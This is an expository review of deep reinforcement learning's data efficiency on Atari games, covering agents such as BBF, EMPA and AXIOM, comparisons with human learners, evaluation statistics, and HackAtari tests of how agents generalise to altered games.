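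Both effects are related to plasticity loss, which Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed without any reinforcement learning. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of image, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear classifier's. The later pairs were no harder, so the drop was due to changes in the network. A deep RL agent is in a similar position because its situations and targets keep changing as its policy improves.

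Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a feedback loop specific to Q-learning. Suppose an agent fires, gets a reward and then replays that step many times. Its estimate of the value of firing rises, both on that screen and on the next one, which looks almost the same. The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate on the next screen, which is now likely to be the one for firing, so the target rises and pushes the original estimate up again. In the worst case, the estimate approaches r / (1 − γ), the value of collecting the same reward r at every step for ever. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 100. In the game Alien, Chen and colleagues found that the action with the highest estimate on the next screen was the same as the previous action far more often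 than chance would explain.

Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodically resetting the last layers of the network to random values while keeping the replay buffer. After each reset, the agent plays badly for a while, then relearns quickly from all the stored experience without overfitting to the earliest part of it. This takes extra computation but no new play. D'Oro and colleagues (2023) extended the idea by also moving the earlier layers part of the way towards random values. Their agent, SR-SPR, could make 16 updates per step without getting worse.

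### Larger networks

Schwarzer and colleagues combined these ideas in an agent called BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster". Its network has 15 layers, compared with five in DQN's, and each layer is four times as wide as in the standard version of its design. BBF makes eight updates per environment step, 32 times as many as DQN. After every 40,000 updates, or about 20 times in a run, it resets the last layers completely and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values.

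After each reset, BBF also gradually changes its learning targets. At first, each target adds up ten real rewards before relying on an estimate of the rest, and the discount factor is 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its value. Over the next 10,000 updates, the number of real rewards falls to three and the discount factor rises to 0.997, at which the same reward counts for 74%. The fresh network therefore learns quickly but roughly about the near future at first, then more accurately about the distant future. Schwarzer and colleagues also kept SPR's prediction task and added weight decay, which discourages large weights and so reduces overfitting.

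*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as the most important part, followed by the higher replay ratio and the resets. But the larger network works only in combination with the other parts. SR-SPR already had resets and frequent updates, yet its performance collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged its network without making other changes.

BBF uses no world model or search, yet it scored about twice as high as SR-SPR and about as high as EfficientZero. A run took ten hours on one processor and half a graphics processor. On the usual 26 Atari games, BBF roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much play. It did the same on the other 29 games, which are harder, with sticky actions switched on, so its performance did not depend heavily on the choice of games. With a lower replay ratio and a million steps, it matched the score Rainbow reaches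 after 20 million.

The amount of data needed to match the original DQN has fallen by a factor of about 500 in eight years. Much of the reduction came from making better use of the data that agents already had. This supports the defenders of deep RL, because it means that learning from rewards does not inherently require as much data as the early agents used. But matching DQN is a weak standard in the harder games, where DQN played far worse than people.

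### Failing to find good play, or failing to learn from it

An agent can do badly because it never comes across good play, or because it does and fails to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to separate the two by comparing what an agent ends up doing with the best it ever did. The measure, averaged over games, is

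gap = (best − learned) / (best − initial)

where "best" is the average return of the top 5% of episodes during training, "learned" is the average return of the trained policy, and "initial" is that of the policy before training. Suppose an agent starts out scoring 100, averages 1,100 in its best 5% of episodes and ends up averaging 420. The gap is 680 / 1,000, or 0.68.

Berseth found that DQN and PPO agents, tested on five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, kept only a little over 30% of the improvement that their own best episodes had shown to be possible. Across all the environments in the study, Berseth puts the share at about half. The gap between the learned policy and the best episodes was similar when only recent episodes were counted, which DQN still had in its replay buffer. In Montezuma's Revenge, a standard example of a game in which agents fail to find rewards, the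 learned policy scored close to zero although the agent had produced many much better episodes.

When Berseth gave the agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, their scores improved, but their best episodes improved by more, which widened the gap between the two. Larger networks also widened the gap. It did not shrink with longer training either, which Berseth takes as a sign that the agents need better ways of learning, not just more data.

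The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because even a player whose skill never changes does better than average in its best 5% of games by luck. To deal with this, Berseth also used small Atari-like games without randomness, in which repeating the recorded actions always repeats the score. The learned policy still fell short of the best recorded episode, but part of the shortfall came from the random actions that DQN takes to explore. With those switched off, the agent came close to its top 5% in the small version of Breakout. The study also tested only DQN and PPO, with only four runs per experiment. BBF, with its resets and frequent updates, may well waste less of its experience.

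### Which numbers to believe

Small differences between agents are hard to trust because deep RL results vary so much from run to run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed so much that a reader could have taken them for the results of two different algorithms.

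Kaiser and colleagues also used five runs per game, and EfficientZero was trained only three times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) ran several Atari 100k agents 100 times on each game, then checked what median scores a researcher would have reported from just a few of those runs. The medians varied so much that some published improvements could have been luck. An agent could also score zero on its 12 worst games out of 26 without changing its median.

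Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs each, it drops about 32 scores at each end and averages the remaining 66 or so. A huge score on Breakout cannot inflate the result, which also varies less between sets of runs than the median does. They also asked researchers to report confidence intervals, and many now do.

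Korkmaz raises a different objection, that rankings at one data budget need not hold at another. C51 and IQN, which learn the whole distribution of possible returns, outperform the older dueling network after 200 million frames, so many Atari 100k papers used agents of this type, such as Rainbow, as baselines. But after 100,000 steps, the dueling network had a median score of 23.0%, against 9.4% for C51 and 5.3% for IQN. Korkmaz argues that this is because a distribution takes more data to learn than an average. A theorem for a simplified setting supports this. It shows that a model with few adjustable features and a larger built-in error can do better over a few episodes, while a more flexible and accurate model does better over many.

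Korkmaz's general point, that rankings can change as agents get more data, is sound. SimPLe lost its advantage by 500,000 steps, and SR-SPR's lead over SPR had faded by a million. But BBF kept its lead over both throughout, so rankings do sometimes carry over. Korkmaz's example also depends on the choice of statistic. C51 had the higher ordinary mean, at 31.1% to the dueling network's 29.2%. The dueling network was ahead on the median and on the weaker games, so the ranking reversed on some measures but not all.

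### Recent results, and games that people still win

Recent agents have made modest gains in overall score. Peng and colleagues improved a world-model agent called Simulus by having it predict events, meaning the parts of the screen that are about to change, as well as the screen itself. This raised its interquartile mean from 91.3% to 100.4% in the new version, EASimulus. They describe this as the first such score above the human reference for a world-model agent, but they left agents that search out of the comparison, and EfficientZero had already reached that level. EASimulus's overall score also depends heavily on the summary statistic used, with a mean of 182% and a median of 77%.

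Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their estimates, which reduces the noise in the Q-learning targets. At two updates per step, this raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%, while a single very wide network with roughly the same number of weights as the five combined scored 72%. The gain in data efficiency again required more computation, about eight times as much for the five networks as for one.

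In *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2025), the agent explores by occasionally taking the action it currently rates lowest, where most agents would take a random one. Early in training the ratings are close to meaningless, so this action is about as good as a random one, but its result tends to differ more from the estimate, and the network therefore learns more from it. Korkmaz reports a 248% improvement over the baseline agent on Atari 100k, with no extra computation. However, a large percentage improvement is easier to achieve from a low starting point, and simple agents score very low on this test.

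Scores on some games have hardly changed. The table gives the average scores of the five-network version of BBF and of EASimulus on six of these games, with human-normalised scores in brackets.

| Game | Human reference | Five-network BBF | EASimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 60 (0.05%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,524 (3%) | 1,406 (3%) |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,205 (15%) | 740 (7%) |
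| Hero | 30,826 | 4,950 (15%) | 7,273 (21%) |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 292 (16%) | 148 (8%) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 1,919 (25%) | 1,431 (17%) |

In Private Eye, both agents barely outperform random play. Mete and colleagues nearly doubled DreamerV3's score on this game by making its model optimistic, but they used 40 million samples, far more than two hours of play provides.

The five-network BBF has its lowest human-normalised scores on these six of the 26 games, so most of its runs on them fall in the bottom quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. An agent can therefore score 96% overall and still beat the human reference on only 10 games. EASimulus scores 100.4% and beats it on 12.

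## People and agents learning the same new game

The human reference scores for Atari don't show how people learn a game or what else they can do with it once they have learned it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) raised both questions using one Atari game, Frostbite.

### The Frostbite argument

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right, then has to get inside before time runs out. Only white floes add a piece to the igloo, and a floe turns blue once the player lands on it. Fish are worth extra points, while polar bears and the water are deadly.

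After 924 hours of training on Frostbite, DQN scored less than 10% of what a professional game tester did. Two later versions reached 83% and 96%, but they learned slowly. The first was below 3.5% after two hours, when random play gets about 1.5%, and reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. Ullman and Tenenbaum, two of the researchers who made this comparison, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and, within 20 minutes of practice, scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the tester's average of 4,335.

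Lake and colleagues call this trial informal, and it compares the best games of two interested players with an average over 30 games. The 924-hour figure is also out of date, since BBF matches DQN's overall Atari results after two hours of play.

Their other argument has held up better. They asked readers to imagine playing Frostbite with a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, touching every floe exactly once or beating a friend by only a little. They conjectured that a competent player could switch with little or no extra practice. DQN cannot, because its network stores only Q(s, a), the expected return under the original scoring. A new goal makes those estimates useless, even though the floes still move as before. Someone who knows how the game works can use that knowledge to plan for the new goal. World-model agents such as DreamerV3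 come closer to this, because in principle they could practise for a new reward inside the model they already have, but that model is accurate only about situations the old policy visited.

Lake and colleagues think people learn quickly because they build causal models of what they see and bring prior knowledge to the task. Even infants expect objects to be solid and to persist, and expect other people to have goals. Adults also reuse what they learned from earlier games. Neural networks can benefit from earlier games to some extent too. One network that had first learned 13 other Atari games needed one or two million frames to reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million. Lake and colleagues found that people still reached those scores in a few minutes. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) makes a similar case for testing machines on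 unfamiliar games, where they have to infer the rules and revise them as they play.

### How quickly people learn

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, measured learning in a larger group. They recruited players online for four games, with 71 people playing Frostbite and 18 or 19 playing each of Venture, Amidar and Stargunner. Players were new to their game, knew only which keys to use, and played for at least 15 minutes. They did better than the leading deep RL agent of the time, a version of Double DQN (DDQN), a refinement of DQN, in Frostbite and Venture, but worse in Amidar and Stargunner.

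People outscored random play within the first minute. On all four games, they passed within a few minutes the score that DDQN reached after 115 hours. Within 15 minutes, they had reached the tester's level on every game except Amidar, and on Frostbite and Venture they had passed the score that DDQN reached after 920 hours.

The learning curves slightly favour the players, because they show each person's best score so far while the tester's score is an average. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the early comparison is unfair in a bigger way, because people start with a working visual system and DDQN has to learn to see as well as to play. But this handicap should matter less the longer the agent trains, and on two of the games people beat even its final score.

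The researchers also changed what Frostbite players knew before their first game. Blurring the birds, fish, crabs and clams into plain shapes made no significant difference. Players averaged 417 points with blurring and 356 without. Those who first read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848, and those who watched an 86-second video of a good game averaged 1,144. Players who watched the video could have copied what they saw, but those who read the manual had no play to copy, so Tsividis and colleagues suspect that players used the information to build a model of the game. The manual, which standard deep RL agents cannot read, raised the average first game from 8% of the tester's score to 43%.

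### Taking the cues away

If people learn fast because of what they already know, a game that makes this knowledge useless should slow them down. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They altered a game, mostly by redrawing it, but kept its shortest solution the same. The player has to fetch a key and carry it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, and the only reward comes at the end. A different group of 120 people played each version.

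| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | About 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes |
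| Every platform and ladder given a different look | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues about objects masked together | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Hiding where the objects were hurt players more than hiding what they were, because a visible block at least gives the player somewhere to go. This may also be why blurring did no harm in Frostbite, where the blurred animals still stood out from the background and the ice and igloo stayed recognisable.

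Dubey and colleagues tested whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see by running a deep RL agent on similar redrawings of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The agent had a curiosity bonus; a standard agent without one had come nowhere near finishing after 10 million steps. Removing the cues about meaning, objects and usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere on the screen and so treats similar patches alike, which means that even an agent that learns from scratch has some built-in assumptions.

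The masked cues appear to explain only part of the gap. In the first small game, people finished in about 3,000 actions, while the agent took about four million, or 37 hours of continuous play by MIT Technology Review's (2018) conversion. That is over 1,000 times as many actions, whereas masking all the object cues in the larger game made people about 11 times slower. The figures are not strictly comparable because the games differ, and 20 minutes may understate the difficulty of the fully masked version because many people gave up on it. The players could also still use much of what they already knew, such as that things fall and that the left key moves the character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers themselves struggled to finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

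Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Lake and colleagues anticipated the objection that people have years of experience and DQN has none. They agreed, but argued that researchers should try to reproduce this head start, either by building it in or by having the machine learn it. Some defenders of deep learning go further and count evolution as an immense pretraining run. On this view, human learning may not be especially efficient, and a network with enough pretraining could match it. Lake and colleagues thought the idea worth exploring but doubted it was realistic. They argued that evolution can change the structure of a brain, while ordinary training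 only adjusts the weights in a network with a fixed structure.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, discussed the evolution objection in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He writes mainly about language models. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

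Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such pretraining. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome's capacity is actually closer to 0.75 gigabytes, since it has about three billion base pairs worth two bits each, which strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define what the brain learns to get better at. In his view, the equivalent of training the weights happens during a person's life.

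This is a good argument against the idea that people inherit something like a trained network. It does not show how much of the human advantage is inherited in some other form, because a useful assumption can be very short. One example is "things that look alike behave alike", and players who could not rely on it took four times as long.

The size of the genome also has no bearing on what people learn in childhood. Patel estimates that the senses raise a person's total to between tens and hundreds of billions of tokens, still far below a model's. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the senses provide at least as much data as the text that leading models train on. These estimates depend on how one converts vision into tokens, and much of what people see is repetitive. Patel's better evidence is that people who are blind or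 deaf miss much of this data and are no less intelligent.

Patel also replies that even a trained model needs a lot of data and expert work to learn a new skill. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, he writes, but AI companies have hundreds of experts write examples and marking schemes for each skill, and a model may make thousands of attempts at a single practice problem. This comparison is fairer than the one with DQN, because both learners start with prior knowledge. But Patel supports it with job listings and industry revenue rather than an experiment, and companies may pay for far more data than a model needs if that makes it more reliable. The comparison also leaves out learning that does not change the model's weights. As the LessWrong post points out, a language model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading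 the documentation once.

In reply to that post, Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, suggested a stricter comparison in which a general-purpose learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in games, videos and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving. He argued that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. The post's author, who defends deep learning, thought it about 60% likely that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive that well, but from around two years of varied driving, far more than 30 hours.

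Patel doubts that larger networks alone will close the gap, although they learn more from the same data. In the standard formula for language models, the error includes one term that shrinks with the number of parameters and another that shrinks with the amount of data. Infinitely many parameters would remove only the first term, and Patel calculates that a model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. One of his readers objected that error in predicting text may be a poor guide to how quickly a model learns a new task.

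### EMPA: learning the rules as a program

Tenenbaum and Gershman, two of Lake's co-authors, helped build EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), which starts with some of the knowledge people have. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Like Schema Networks, an earlier system that learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, EMPA does not learn a policy by trial and error.

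EMPA represents a game as a short program in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). The program lists the types of object and how each moves, what happens when two types touch, and how the game is won or lost. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible programs. EMPA ranks them with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here θ is a candidate program, s the sequence of states so far and a the actions taken. All programs start out equally likely, so their ranking depends on how well each one predicts what has happened. The calculation has separate parts for freely moving objects, collisions, and wins and losses, so EMPA does not have to treat every complete program as a separate hypothesis.

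Suppose the player touches a red block and dies. EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect and that all red blocks behave alike, so it learns from this one death to avoid every red block on every level. Q-learning would only lower its value estimate for that action on that screen and on others the network treats as similar. In the experiments, DDQN typically ran into deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while EMPA and people did so only a handful of times.

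EMPA explores by planning to bring together types of object that it has not yet seen touch, even when this takes many steps. It plans by searching through possible sequences of actions, using the most probable program as a simulator. It gives imagined states credit for reaching a goal, for completing a step towards one and for getting closer, so it does not have to find a distant reward by chance.

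Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each with four to six levels. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one who wins only two in the same number of steps scores 0.0008. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow was no better on average. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA and the median person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had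 not won a third level after a million steps.

DDQN and Rainbow could not have matched people in this comparison, as the researchers acknowledge, because people usually finished within 1,000 actions, while these agents were still moving at random. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to learn to identify them from images. The most informative comparison is between EMPA and weakened versions of itself. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed about as often as DDQN. An agent that knows what form the rules take therefore still needs to take actions that reveal them.

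EMPA's main limitation is that the games are written in the same language as its hypotheses, so the true rules are nearly always among the candidates. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work outside these games, though language models that write down a game's rules have since loosened this restriction. EMPA also cannot handle rules that involve chance. A later model of this kind, in *Language and Experience* (2025), solved all ten of its test games within ten lives, while the median person solved nine. People varied widely. In a game that required trying combinations of objects, a quarter were about as efficient as the model and 40% made little progress.

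### AXIOM: finding the objects in the pixels

*AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025), from the company VERSES, describes an agent that takes the screen image as input and has no neural network or replay buffer. It consists of four mixture models, which sort data into clusters. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third holds a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, which all objects share. The fourth predicts which motion comes next, and whether there will be a reward, from information such as an object's type, the player's action and the nearest other object.

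AXIOM adds a cluster whenever none of the existing ones explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it also tries to merge clusters. For example, if the player lost points when the ball hit several places along the bottom of the screen, merging those events gives a rule for the whole bottom edge. Without merging, AXIOM's total reward in the game Hunt fell from 206 to 48. AXIOM chooses actions by simulating their consequences and adding up the expected reward and information gain.

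Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten simple games they had designed, for 10,000 steps each, a tenth of the number allowed in Atari 100k. AXIOM collected more reward on average than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games. In Hunt, for example, BBF averaged a reward of only 4 and DreamerV3 only 6. AXIOM tied with the better of the two in two more games. The researchers write that AXIOM did at least as well in every game, but their own results show it behind both in Cross and Drive. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

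The researchers also changed the objects' shapes or colours halfway through some runs. New shapes did little harm, but new colours made AXIOM classify familiar objects as unknown types and relearn their behaviour, unless the researchers had set it in advance to identify objects by shape.

The test games suit AXIOM's assumptions well, since every object is a patch of a single colour that moves along a simple path. Heins and colleagues say the main limitation is that the assumptions are built by hand, and they leave Atari and Minecraft for future work. AXIOM is evidence that the right assumptions save a lot of data, but it doesn't show that anyone knows which assumptions are right for more complicated games.

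### Assumptions from pretraining

Pretraining can supply background knowledge that nobody has programmed by hand. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models with people, EMPA, DDQN and EfficientZero V2 on 12 VGDL games. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They received a text list of coloured objects and their positions, with general hints about such games but not the rules. Their weights did not change during play, so anything they learned about a game came from the record of moves and reasoning in their input.

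Most of these models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. DDQN and EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more, even though EfficientZero V2 was designed to learn from less data. People solved 75% of the levels, the best language model 65%, EMPA 64%, DDQN 28% and the smallest language model 11%. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because people had one minute per level and the language models had a limited number of steps.

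This supports the objection that it is unfair to compare people with networks that have no prior knowledge. A network with enough prior knowledge can learn a new game about as quickly as a person, at least when it does not have to interpret the screen. This does not answer Patel's complaint about the total amount of data, because the network acquired that knowledge from far more text than anyone could read.

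People were still better at using what they had just learned. After winning a level once, they typically needed 32 steps to win it again, while the language models needed between 45 and 88. Some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one.

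## Trained agents on slightly altered Atari games

Someone who can play Breakout can usually still play it if the paddle is a few pixels higher. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested whether a deep RL agent could too. They trained A3C, a policy-gradient agent that plays several copies of a game at once, on ordinary Breakout, then tested it without further training on four versions with the same physics but different layouts. One had the higher paddle, and another had a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around. A third had a single group of bricks that reappeared somewhere else after each hit. The fourth had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

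### Breakout with a raised paddle

Kansky and colleagues compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns short rules of cause and effect about objects. Each rule lists conditions that together make something happen at the next step. For example, one rule might be that the ball earns a point when it touches a brick of a certain colour. Training searches for a small set of rules that predicts all the data the system has been given. To choose its actions, the system picks the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the rules to find how to get it. The rules use objects' positions relative to their neighbours, so a rule about the ball and the paddle still applies when the paddle is higher.

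Because the Schema Network takes a list of labelled objects as input, the researchers also trained a version of A3C that received object labels along with the image. The table gives average scores. Dropped balls lower the score.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, with object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
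| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, used these results in *Deep Learning* (2018), a broad critique of the field. He was responding to a popular video which said that DQN, in its best-known trick, digs a tunnel through the wall in Breakout because it realises this is the most effective way to win. Marcus replied that the system has no concept of a tunnel or a wall and has only learned what to do in particular situations, which is why small changes make it fail. In his view, neural networks generalise well only when the test resembles the training data, so that they can interpolate between examples they have seen. He added that his own company had found similar failures in a slalom game.

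The Breakout comparison is weaker evidence than Marcus made it sound. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had. Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on ordinary Breakout after that training, so we don't know how much its score fell when the paddle moved, and it may have played the original game badly too. Its scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 around the average of 0.6. The Schema Network had an easier task in some ways, since it did not have to find the objects itself and its method requires a game without randomness. Marcus conceded in a footnote that the network apparently could not handle as many different games as DQN.

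Another of the group's experiments is more convincing, because both systems trained on the same 200,000 frames until they stopped improving. Hitting a brick of any of six colours earned a point, and hitting one of two other colours lost one. In training, the bad bricks appeared in random places. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference and averaged 1.6 with object labels and −3.8 without.

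### Changes that make a game harder

Later researchers tested agents on the Atari games themselves. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used the modes and difficulty settings built into many of the games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). The games' designers chose these settings, so experimenters could not pick changes to suit their argument. Around the same time, Witty and colleagues built a version of Amidar with adjustable parameters, which gave them more control over what changed but covered only one game.

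DQN generalised poorly to the new modes. Farebrother and colleagues also tried regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. It is routine in supervised learning, but researchers rarely used it with Q-learning. The team studied how it affected overfitting and how it affected trained networks that went on to learn a new mode.

However, people also do worse when a game gets harder, so an agent's lower score on a harder mode does not show that it learned the original game in the wrong way.

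### HackAtari: making the games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made Atari games easier. A player who understands a game should do at least as well when it gets easier, so a large drop in performance suggests that the agent was relying on something else. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers wrote HackAtari, which overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. It offers more than 224 variations of at least 33 games. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo tries to reach her joey, one variation removes the monkeys and falling coconuts in her way.

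Their clearest example is Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle's height therefore indicates the ball's height, and an agent can return the ball by watching the opponent. The opponent's position is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts reward in training but is incidental to the task.

To test for the shortcut, Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed and used it to detect when the ball is heading towards the agent. While it is, HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle still by resetting it to its previous position. The ball moves as before, and the opponent is no harder to beat. With this change, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. These scores are not far above the −20.6 of random play.

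Importance maps, a common way of inspecting a network, would not have revealed that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. These maps mark the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice. In Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer would conclude that the agent was paying attention to all the right things.

### Agents and people on the same variations

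The full experiment covered 32 variations of 17 games. The agents included DQN, two newer variants of DQN, C51, PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel. Every agent had trained for 200 million frames, only on the original games.

For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people online to play one variation each. Every participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Blüml and colleagues report that 160 people finished the study and that 128 remained after exclusions, but elsewhere they give the number of participants as 134.

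They measured the effect of each variation as

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

A value of 0 means the player's margin over random play did not change, +100% means it doubled, and −100% means it disappeared. In Frostbite, one variation lines up the ice floes and stops them drifting. Random play scored 71 on the original and 7.5 on the variation. People's scores rose from 1,373 to 7,540, a +479% change in margin, while DQN's fell from 5,431 to 198, a −96% change in margin.

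People improved on 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half of its margin on 10 of the 15, and Blüml and colleagues report that the other agents had even larger drops. The table gives scores before and after the change for eight of the games.

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
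| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: the floes line up and stop | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong: the opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Asterix: the player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
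| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

Freeway is the most striking case. Crossing the road is trivial with the cars stopped, but DQN never got across, and two of the other agents also scored zero.

### How far the results go

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep RL agents consistently learn shortcuts. Their Pong experiment is strong evidence of a shortcut, because they changed little besides the cue they suspected the agents were using. In other games, performance can collapse for a different reason. In Kangaroo, for example, the player earns points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the joey, and the agents had learned to go after the monkeys. Removing the monkeys took away the agents' main source of points. This is closer to changing the goal than to simplifying the game, at least for an agent that learns about the game only through its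 score. The human players, by contrast, had read a description of the game before they played.

Colour changes also had mixed effects. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red did not hurt DQN or PPO, but turning the paddle and ball red ruined both agents' performance. These agents receive a small grey image, so a change in colour appears as a change in brightness. The ball takes up very few pixels, and a network that has only seen it at one brightness may lose track of it at another.

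The researchers picked the 15 variations for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results do not show how often agents fail on easier games in general. Some agents did far better on some variations. In a version of Star Gunner where the flying enemies did not move, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, although PPO's fell. IMPALA's huge gain in Asterix is less impressive, because random play also scored about nine times as much on that variation as on the original game.

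The count for IMPALA is also slightly unfair. The ten games on which it lost more than half include Bowling, where its score rose from 45 to 62. The formula gives a loss there because the score from random play rose by more, from 63 to 90.

Averaged over all 17 games, IMPALA stayed above the human reference even on the altered versions. This is the best evidence that deep RL agents can cope with such changes, but the comparison is biased in IMPALA's favour. The reference scores come from professionals playing the original games, and people would score higher on an easier game. In Freeway with the cars stopped, for example, the online players averaged 36 crossings, while the professional reference on the normal game is 29.6.

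It is not clear why IMPALA held up better than the others. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its smoother updates and its method of collecting data helped. Its larger network might also be responsible. Comparing IMPALA with PPO could help settle this, but the paper describes PPO's network inconsistently, as the standard small one in one place and as similar to IMPALA's in another.

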